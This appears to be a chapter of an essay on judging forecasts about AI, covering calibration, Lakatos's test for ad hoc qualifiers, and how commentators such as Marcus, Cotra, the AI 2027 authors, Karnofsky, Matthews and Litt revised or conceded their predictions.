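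The threshold is the loss a precaution causes divided by the loss it prevents, so it changes from case to case. A precaution that works only half the time is worth taking if the chance of the loss is at least 4 per cent. If the halt Pell wants would cause a loss of 30 on this scale, the threshold is 60 per cent, the same as her published estimate, and even a slight exaggeration in that estimate would matter. Pell might reply that extinction is far worse than a loss of 50. If it is a loss of 5,000, the threshold drops to 0.6 per cent, and she does not need to claim 60 per cent, let alone 90.

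This arithmetic justifies the precaution but not a forecast of 90 per cent. Someone who said 5 per cent and someone who said 90 would both have been right to pay 1 to avoid losing 50, so we can't use that decision to judge which of them estimated the danger better. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event never comes, the person who said 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and the person who said 90 scores 0.81. A single miss doesn't prove that 90 was unreasonable, but the person who said it can't count the miss as a success for caution.

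An inflated forecast also makes bad precautions look good. If the chance of losing 50 is 5 per cent, it is worth paying up to 2.5 to avoid the loss, and if the chance is 90 per cent, it is worth paying up to 45. A measure that costs 20 would be wasteful at 5 per cent but well worth buying at 90 per cent. Garfinkel thought that overestimating the danger from AI does similar harm, because it leads people to neglect other risks, makes members of the community anxious, and puts off people who might have helped.

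A reader can tell caution from error by checking whether the speaker declared a safety margin beforehand. An engineer who expects ten-tonne lorries but builds a bridge for thirty-tonne ones writes down both numbers, and nobody later accuses the engineer of misjudging the lorries. Pell could have done the same in 2023 by saying, "I put the chance at 10 per cent, but the loss would be permanent, so I want a halt anyway." Instead, she published 60 per cent as her estimate. If she says in 2040 that she was erring on the safe side, either 60 per cent was never her real estimate or she added the margin later.

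By this test Altman's defence is weak. Barrientos quotes him as saying that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today". "Probably" means more likely than not, which is a much stronger claim than that there was a real risk worth discussing. The quotation gives no date, so the prediction could still come true. Amodei's defence is stronger because his warning about entry-level jobs said only "could", but without a probability nobody can say how much of it was forecast and how much was margin.

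### An error in the author's favour, with the numbers attached

Dismissing every admission that suits the speaker would be a mistake. When AI improves faster than nearly everyone expected, people who worry about fast progress will honestly find that many of their errors came from underestimating it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR and thinks the world is profoundly unprepared for what may be coming, was in that position in 2026.

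In January she had forecast the "time horizon" that AI agents would reach by the end of the year. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the agent completes about half the time. The best model at that point had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend of earlier years gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. She put a 20 per cent chance on less than about 15 hours and another 20 per cent on more than about 40.

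By early March she had written on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this was much too conservative. A model released in February had reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

This error flatters the author, who was already worried about AI and found it moving even faster than she had feared. But anyone can see how large the error was, because an outcome of 100 hours would be far beyond the level she had given AI a one-in-five chance of passing. Her forecast could also have proved too high, if AI had stalled at ten hours.

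She also kept her more alarming forecast unchanged. In January she had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully take over AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her this seemed high. After the February result, 10 per cent felt about right to her again, but she didn't go higher, because research also takes judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed weaker than people. She thought the software forecast had limited bearing on the bigger question. Pell, by contrast, went from 60 to 90 without naming any evidence.

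In August Cotra reviewed ten more of her January forecasts, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five fields she had named a task she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance.

| Field | 80 per cent task | By mid-August | 20 per cent task | By mid-August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
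| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

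She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December (five times 0.8, plus five times 0.2), and about three by mid-August if progress is even over the year. Her count is three to five, depending on the unclear ones, so AI was either on her schedule or ahead of it. Readers can work this out only because she published the probabilities in January.

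She was just as careful with the mathematics paper. After a run of proofs of open problems that summer, she first thought that AI had clearly managed it. When she said so in public, several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She still felt that AI had met the forecast in spirit, since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. But she marked it as ambiguous, even though a success would have supported her view that AI was moving fast.

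She also didn't think the faster milestones should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. She also said that people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish. That remark could be read as a boast, but readers also learn from it that her critics had expected her to miss in the other direction, and can check the table to see who was closer.

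## Qualifiers that leave the conclusion intact

Cotra could have counted the mathematics paper as a success by reading her forecast a little more loosely. People whose forecasts have failed can also reinterpret them, or add a qualifier, and then admit the error without changing their conclusion. Pell used a qualifier when she limited her concession about controlling AI to today's systems.

Most such qualifiers are of four kinds:

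- A condition. Garrick: "Even if these systems get more reliable, they won't get reliable enough."
- A narrower scope. Garrick: "When I said they needed checking, I meant only work where mistakes are hard to spot."
- A changed definition. Voss: "By human-level AI, I mean AI that earns us a billion dollars a year."
- A substitute cause. Pell: "Fine, engineers can control it. Then some government will use it to enslave everyone else."

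Any of these might be true, and a true qualifier can improve a theory. Readers therefore need a way to tell whether a qualifier improves a claim or only protects it from refutation.

### Lakatos's test

Lakatos allowed scientists to protect the hard core of a theory by revising the assumptions around it, but he did not accept every revision. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) compared successive versions of a theory, each adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term to deal with something the previous version got wrong. The series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts some fact that nobody had reason to expect before. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. A reader can check at once whether a version predicts anything new, but it may take indefinitely long to find out whether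 the prediction is true.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* contrasts these astronomers with Philip Gosse, a naturalist who had to reconcile fossils with a world created in 4004 BC. Gosse proposed that God had created the fossils along with everything else. His proposal was ad hoc because it would have fitted any fossil and so predicted nothing.

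Astronomers later tried the same thing with Mercury and predicted a planet close to the Sun, but nobody ever found one. That revision was theoretically progressive because its prediction could fail.

The new prediction also has to be surprising. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white will probably find more white swans, but Lakatos did not count that as progress. A theory gets no credit for predicting what its rivals also predict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

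A qualifier can improve a claim, as it did for the rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals two. Restricting the rule to solids without holes excludes the picture frame, which breaks it, but also excludes some solids that obey it. A cube with a square tunnel drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 is two. Mathematicians eventually found that each tunnel lowers the total by two and each ring-shaped face raises it by one. The drilled cube has one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so its total is two. The amended rule covers more solids than the original did, and gives a definite total for shapes that nobody has counted yet.

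A qualifier that only narrows a claim can still be worth adding, because the narrower claim is more likely to be true. But the narrower claim also gives the conclusion less support, so the speaker should narrow the conclusion too.

### Applying it to the four qualifiers

Garrick's "reliable enough" is ad hoc because he doesn't say how reliable the systems must be. However much they improve, he can ask for more. If he predicted that firms will still employ one checker for every ten AI agents in December 2028, he could turn out to be wrong.

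Pell has a harder job, because the systems she fears don't exist yet and a direct test might be fatal. She could look for a milder consequence. If control methods stop working on cleverer systems, they may well become a little less reliable with each generation, and researchers can measure that. But if she expects them to work perfectly up to some point and then fail without warning, no earlier result can count for or against her. She might still be right, though she would have to make the case by argument alone.

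Garrick's narrower scope is better than his condition because it gives people a prediction they can test. If his claim covers only work where mistakes are hard to spot, agents should do well where a computer can check the answer and badly where it can't. That could be a better theory than his 2023 one, but it supports less of his old conclusion, since agents may now be doing the easily checked work with nobody able to stop them. Hinton, by contrast, predicted nothing new when he narrowed his forecast in 2025 by saying he had meant only image analysis.

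Elon Musk changed the scope of a forecast without conceding anything. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that by the end of 2027 it would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk had only quietly pushed back the date, but the new forecast also excludes physical work and drops the "probably". It is testable, but Musk didn't explain why AI missed the first date, so nobody can tell whether he has allowed for the reason this time.

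Lakatos had changed definitions in mind when he complained of a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation". Definitions can be loosened or tightened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people in all areas. In *Review of past predictions* (2025), Marcus predicted that people would weaken that definition or define AGI in financial terms, as Voss does. A weaker or financial definition makes it easier to announce success.

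Other qualifiers raise the standard for success. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people who maintain the proof-checking program Lean have verified the proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. The magazine's introduction to their article calls this a "radical new definition" and concludes that mathematics isn't under threat after all.

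The idea is older than the introduction suggests. Since 1976, when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem about maps, philosophers have debated whether a proof counts if nobody can follow it. The definition may also be a good account of what mathematicians value. But if universities and companies want answers more than insight, mathematicians' jobs are in just as much danger under either definition. To pass Lakatos's test, the definition would have to lead to a prediction, such as that mathematicians won't be able to build anything on the new proof.

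A substitute cause can be the best of the four qualifiers, as it was with Neptune. Pell's, that governments will misuse obedient machines, is much weaker. If she accepts that engineers can control AI and still says 60 per cent, she has to raise her estimate for that case tenfold from her original 6 per cent. None of her three published reasons concerned such misuse. She may have discovered a real danger, but she needs to give her readers a new argument for it and some early warning sign to look for.

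### Hedges before and after the outcome

Scientists qualify their claims all the time, and usually nobody should hold it against them. But a hedge added after the outcome protects the claim from being proved wrong, rather than limiting it as a hedge stated beforehand would.

Marcus qualified his predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (2022), months before OpenAI released the model. He predicted that without external aids GPT-4 wouldn't drive a car reliably or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. Readers therefore knew beforehand that he wouldn't be wrong if GPT-4 drove well with the help of other software. He also said GPT-4 would keep its predecessor's basic faults if, as he had heard, it had essentially the same design.

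An early hedge can still be too vague to narrow a claim. Hardly any outcome could contradict Marcus's March 2022 statement that AI "may" already be running into the limits of scaling, the practice of improving systems by making them larger and training them on more data.

People can also name a test in advance. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that over three decades, the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named as a future warning sign of dangerous AI. If so, anyone who agreed at the time will find it hard to dismiss the proof now. Yudkowsky also predicts that the same methods will make AI better at building AI, but the proof doesn't settle that.

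### Marcus from 2022 to 2026

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that larger networks were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy. He thought AI would probably also need older methods that manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. He wrote about money in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023) and again in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026).

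| Subject | 2022 and 2023 | November 2026 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | No genuine understanding of language or the world | Poor at following instructions, and worse than advertised |
| Scaling | Perhaps close to diminishing returns | Not discussed |
| Reliability | Frequent errors and made-up facts, with no solution in sight | Perhaps improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the investment |
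| Money | Revenue is small and might never come | Profits remain elusive |

Marcus's emphasis has clearly moved from what AI can do to whether it makes money, but he didn't invent the financial argument to replace one that had failed. He was writing about reliability in 2022, and in 2023 he said he had been complaining about made-up facts for 22 years. He warned in August 2023 that the bubble could burst. By his own account, his next article predicted price wars, thin profits and the loss of OpenAI's lead.

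The financial argument has shifted from revenue to profit, though. The 2023 essay began with revenue, then rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Marcus allowed that it could grow a thousandfold but called that "mighty speculative". Anthropic's annualised revenue has since grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 Marcus wrote about profit, which also depends on costs.

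The 2023 essay also argued that if made-up facts couldn't be fixed, generative AI probably wouldn't earn a trillion dollars a year, and so probably wouldn't have the impact people expected. A week after the November article, Claude and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. An unprofitable technology can evidently do remarkable things, so poor profits are now weaker evidence that AI won't matter much.

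In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that AGI hadn't arrived, that the 250,000-page proof might not be very useful, and that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also thought current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That last qualifier is a good one because a similar system could refute it by proving a comparable conjecture unaided.

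His remark about reliability is the weakest point in the November article. He concedes that the systems may be getting better but says they "may not improve fast enough" to repay the trillions spent on them. He gives no figure for how fast would be enough, so the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

Marcus admitted one error in the article, that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". This concession is about timing, and it understates what happened. In 2023 he doubted that OpenAI could live up to a valuation of $29 billion. In November 2026 he wrote that its rival Anthropic would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion when it went public, about fifty times as much. Even after a 90 per cent crash, Anthropic would be worth five times the OpenAI valuation he had doubted. He may still be right that these companies can't make a profit. But he attributed the recent falls in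 AI companies' value to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and the Democrats' election victory, neither of which follows from his economic argument.

He had reassessed the "wall" article two years after publishing it, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the article was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling wouldn't be enough. He would change little besides the examples and slightly soften the title. He described the article's subject the same way to Communications of the ACM. The body of the article supports that description, but the subtitle was about what it would take for AI "to make real progress", and a reader could fairly have expected less than GPT-4. In Fortune (2025) the claim was that "pure scaling" might be hitting a wall, which is narrower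 than the same claim about deep learning.

Marcus had already retreated in a similar way in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, granted that any given answer was now more likely to be right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. If he thinks the problem can remain after such flaws are fixed, he should say which flaws would have to disappear before he would call it solved.

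Marcus has sometimes done something close to that. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, settled on ten tasks for judging AI at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at approximately zero. He also twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet. These predictions can fail, and they support his theory more than *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* does, in which he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and reprinted nearly everything else. Predicting stupid errors from GPT-5 after seeing them from GPT-4 adds little support, although some of his rivals did expect the errors to go away.

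His most interesting prediction from 2022 was that within a decade AI developers would shift from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques. Today's leading systems run code, search the web and use other programs, so he deserves some credit. But he should say in advance which systems count as combinations. Otherwise he can attribute every success to the added techniques and every failure to the language model.

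Whether AI companies make a profit matters little to AI risk. A company can lose money on a system it can't control. A crash might slow AI down by cutting off money for training, but it wouldn't make existing systems safer. So anyone who took the "wall" as a reason not to worry can't simply replace it with the bubble. Marcus doesn't use the bubble to reassure anyone. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he wrote that the leading companies had no serious plan for the risks, though he doesn't worry much about extinction. Later that month, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued against leaving safety to the companies.

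### AI 2027 and its later dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything, and in one of its two endings it wipes out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI the year before. He had a good record, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that his 2021 forecast of the following years could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of them. (Alexander, who writes that blog, is also one of the scenario's authors.)

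Kokotajlo later wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the forecasters now expected AI to do its own research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several news articles had made substantial errors about their views.

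By April the dates had moved closer again. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August the forecasters estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario.

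The three give different accounts of where this leaves them:

- Kokotajlo thinks the world is roughly following the scenario, only more slowly. At 75 per cent of its speed the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.
- Lifland says he never fully trusted the model behind the original forecast. It gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer.
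- Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time in August, found the current model too confident. It gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered that to 60.

Lifland's allowance was a hedge made before the outcome was known, and Kokotajlo has said that 2027 was only ever a central estimate. But the year in the title, like Marcus's "wall", had no hedge, and many people took it for a firm prediction.

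These revisions do fairly well on Lakatos's test. The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions, so they aren't just postponing the event whenever it fails to arrive. Their single figure for the speed of progress also yields predictions for the next year or two that could turn out to be wrong. But the figure is rough, because it depends on which measures they include, and they dropped some older predictions from the August count.

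They were less strict with some of their misses. Their largest error was on how prominent AI is in the public mind, where a survey showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI does seem more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but this changes the definition after the outcome, and it would be more convincing if they named the better measure before the next survey. They were blunter about their prediction that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, calling that part of the scenario "more of a miss".

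In August the forecasters also made their forecasts conditional on AI advancing "as fast as is technically feasible", for example without governments slowing it down. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed the opposite of what their supplementary materials implied. The hedge came late for the forecasts they had already published, but it is early for the Automated Coder, which hasn't arrived, and they announced it openly. But something will always be delaying AI a little, such as a lawsuit or an electricity shortage. Unless the forecasters say how much delay cancels the forecast, they could blame almost any missed date on such delays.

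The August update changed no policy recommendations. *AI 2027* was a forecast and made none, and the group published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post on domestic regulation only in 2026, shortly before the update. Through every revision, the group has continued to believe that people should prepare for superhuman AI within a few years.

That seems reasonable for a delay of a year or two. If an international agreement takes five years to negotiate, governments that want one before the Automated Coder arrives are already late, whether the arrival is in 2027 or 2029. A median forecast of 2045 would be different, because governments could then watch several more generations of AI before making any burdensome commitment.

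## Concessions that changed a conclusion

The dates in *AI 2027* could move by a year or two without changing its advice. A few well-known sceptics, by contrast, gave up the claim their scepticism rested on and explained which part of their reasoning had failed.

### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Holden Karnofsky first heard the argument that a very powerful AI might not share human values in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. It came from people who admired MIRI. He could see the logic, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the argument, and he took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

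In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI that included a guess at the missing counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts to reach a goal. He thought people might instead build a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, as a route planner does.

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how Karnofsky came to abandon this view. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in AI risk, or feared looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore the book or pan it, but it got a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell,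 a leading researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak, and none of the researchers among the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

This concession was load-bearing, because his case against supporting MIRI had relied on those counterarguments. He came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise, since the risks mix technical and social questions that no branch of computer science has much reason to study. He also decided to spend more time investigating arguments that sound wacky and lack expert backing.

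Karnofsky's grant-making changed too. In May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped to lead. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and that this change was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's taking on work on AI risk.

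Learning that nobody has refuted an argument is a good reason to take it more seriously, but how much more depends on how many people have tried. Karnofsky said few had. He also had evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It was advancing quickly and made agents look easier to build than tools. Companies have since built many agents, so he was probably right to stop relying on the distinction between tools and agents.

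He also asked how far he had been at fault, and decided that, as far as he could tell, he hadn't been stubborn or illogical; new observations had changed his mind. He changed his way of reasoning anyway, and didn't use this defence to protect the old conclusion, as someone making an excusing concession would.

### Matthews makes the same mistake later

In the summer of 2015, a few months after Karnofsky gave up his inference from the experts' silence, the journalist Dylan Matthews made the same one. He was reporting on a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had thought of them as people who bought bednets and campaigned for hens' welfare, and was surprised to find most of them discussing AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from the world's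 poorest people and most vulnerable animals.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He names two rules of thumb that misled him. One, from Karnofsky, was that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. The other was a bias against anything that resembled futurism. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people took too many leaps of imagination.

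Anyone who applied both rules strictly would ignore every new technology until it had arrived and large institutions had noticed it. Many readers probably use the same rules, so naming the rules helps them more than the admission alone would.

Matthews now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more". He cites Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025, which he calls very accurate. They erred mostly by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews thought the actual figure would be $650 billion to $700 billion.

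These are good reasons to trust the group about how fast AI will grow, but they don't show that it is right about catastrophe. Matthews limits his concession to having wrongly dismissed the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and he says the people he met in 2015 disagree about how dangerous it is. His examples of successful careers are better evidence that people gained influence than that they made AI safer. Chris Olah, for instance, went on to co-found Anthropic, and if AI ends badly, founding an AI company may have contributed.

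Matthews's new rule also resembles his old one. He used to defer to mainstream institutions, and now he defers to a community that he chose after seeing that it had been right. In 2015 he would have had trouble telling that community apart from the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists he mentions, whose predictions went badly wrong. Karnofsky's remedy of investigating odd arguments for longer works even when nobody yet knows which group to trust. In practice Matthews does something similar. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30 per cent annual economic growth outright, and now he hears it out with extreme scepticism.

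### Litt pays up early

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had often pushed back against hype about AI, put money on his doubts. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of Matthew Barnett's colleagues at Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms on a prediction market. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030:

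- the best AI models could write papers in number theory as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025;
- they could do the research on their own, without detailed mathematical guidance;
- each paper used no more than $100,000 worth of computing.

Litt would judge the outcome, and he said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear.

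Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt three times as much, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. If p is the chance that AI would succeed, Litt could expect to make money only if:

250 × (1 − p) > 750 × p, or p < 25 per cent

Litt stayed cautious for most of a year. In July 2025, in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), he said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In January 2026, in an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he compared the open problems that AI had solved to the easier and medium-difficulty questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He doubted that AI was making mathematicians more than a per cent or two more productive. He said the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months.

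The next month Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," in a post partly reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He had been slowly shortening his timelines for a year, but he thought he had still misjudged what existing models could do. He said the error showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had mostly been cautious. Few people admit that their tone was wrong, although readers probably remember a commentator's tone better than the qualifiers. By April he was saying in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI was changing mathematics even by solving easy problems.

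Then the results became harder to discount. In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend it to the *Annals* without hesitation, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results. It said the computing for each cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of what the bet allowed. Willison (2026) noted, however, that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

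Litt conceded within days, more than three and a half years before the deadline, because he expected to lose very soon. The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper, and Litt himself said that what he had bet against "still has not happened". He had once described the bet as a stand-in for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, and in August he thought they did high-quality work in only a small part of the field. A judge who wanted to keep his $750 could have used any of these points to hold out.

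He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, as he might expect of a person. He had also noticed that models knew far more mathematics than any human but still did no good research, and had inferred that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities proved easier to acquire than he expected, and others proved unnecessary because the models were so superhuman in other respects.

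That last admission affects more than the bet. People often argue that AI can't do a job because it lacks a skill humans use for that work. The argument fails if AI can do the job another way. Garrick's claim about supervision would face the same objection if he had based it on a list of missing human skills.

But Litt's concession has little direct bearing on catastrophe. Besiroglu, who won, is also one of the three authors who called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. Someone can accept that AI will soon write first-rate mathematics and still expect people to control it, unless their reason for expecting control was, like Garrick's, that AI was weak. Litt's own recommendations were about his profession. He said academic mathematics needed to change quickly and funders risked missing a huge opportunity.

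### Withdrawing an argument and keeping the opinion

Ben Garfinkel retreated less fully in his reflections on his 2022 post about Yudkowsky's forecasting record. The post's overall claim was that Yudkowsky's early mistakes at least offset the reasons for giving his estimates special weight, so people should trust them no more than those of other established researchers. After the discussion, Garfinkel said that he had hardly explored how to weigh the mistakes against those reasons, and that readers could fairly call the claim under-supported. In a second version, he would either defend the claim properly or drop it and present the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

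He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen his examples. He had read a lot of old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier, and used the cases that came to mind first. He had meant to say that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he couldn't show the examples were representative. Two commenters had persuaded him that one example, about one of Yudkowsky's theoretical arguments, needed more caveats or should be removed.

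Garfinkel stood by most of the rest, including his view that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some defenders had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age start an organisation and spend years working on such a forecast, and that the forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present warning. He also kept his earlier points about pioneers and about the harm done by overestimating the danger.

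So the concession was load-bearing for the post, which no longer supports any particular verdict on how far to trust Yudkowsky. Garfinkel kept the evidence but withdrew the claim to have shown that the verdict was right, without conceding that it was false.

The psychologist Christopher Chabris made the same distinction when he disowned a 1992 study. He and a co-author had reported that chess masters rely more on the right side of the brain than the left to recognise positions. "These claims may be true, but not because of our experiment," he wrote. The two had analysed the data in many ways and published the most favourable result.

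### Asking scientists to disown their findings

Chabris was one of the organisers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited psychologists to submit statements about their own published work. Each statement had to meet four conditions:

- The study reported a new empirical finding.
- The author had lost confidence in its main result.
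- The main reason was a theoretical or methodological problem in the design or analysis.
- The author took responsibility for the error.

The second condition excluded peripheral concessions, and the last two excluded most excuses. Researchers did not qualify if they had lost faith in their results only because other laboratories couldn't repeat them.

Some of the statements overturned a finding. Julia Strand had reported that people needed less effort to follow speech in noise if they watched a circle that pulsed with the sound. While trying to extend the work, she found that a programming error had slowed the responses recorded without the circle. Her corrected article reported that the circle increased effort.

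The organisers had six statements by July 2018 and eventually got 13. Rohrer recalled on Social Science Space that barely anybody submitted a statement, even though almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed.

An anonymous survey suggests that many more people could have done so. Of the 316 scientists who answered, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. The loss of confidence was on public record in only 17 per cent of those cases. About 38 respondents, or 12 per cent, had a case that met the project's strict conditions, nearly three times the number of statements. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through groups interested in research methods, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

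Those who had stayed silent could give several reasons. The most common reason, given by 68 per cent, was that they did not feel sure enough. 46 per cent thought disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, 33 per cent worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24 per cent worried about how people would see it.

If commentators on AI behave at all similarly, Karnofsky, Matthews and Litt are unusual mainly for having spoken up. A commentator who has never made a load-bearing concession may have had doubts and kept them private, so readers of the old articles may still rely on claims the commentator now doubts. Even a published correction can fail to reach readers. In 2014 two psychologists helped overturn their own finding that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more often managers. In January 2018 a national German newspaper repeated the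 original claim, and its journalist printed a correction only after someone alerted her.

### A move towards less concern

The three sceptics all came to take AI more seriously, but Garfinkel's views seem to have moved the other way some years before he wrote about Yudkowsky. In July 2020 he gave a long interview, published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Answering questions about it afterwards in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that people in his community had become noticeably less pessimistic over the previous three years. They thought a sudden leap in AI less likely, and they were less inclined to expect very advanced AI very soon. He did not clearly remember what he had believed at the start of that period, but thought his views had differed at most slightly from theirs.

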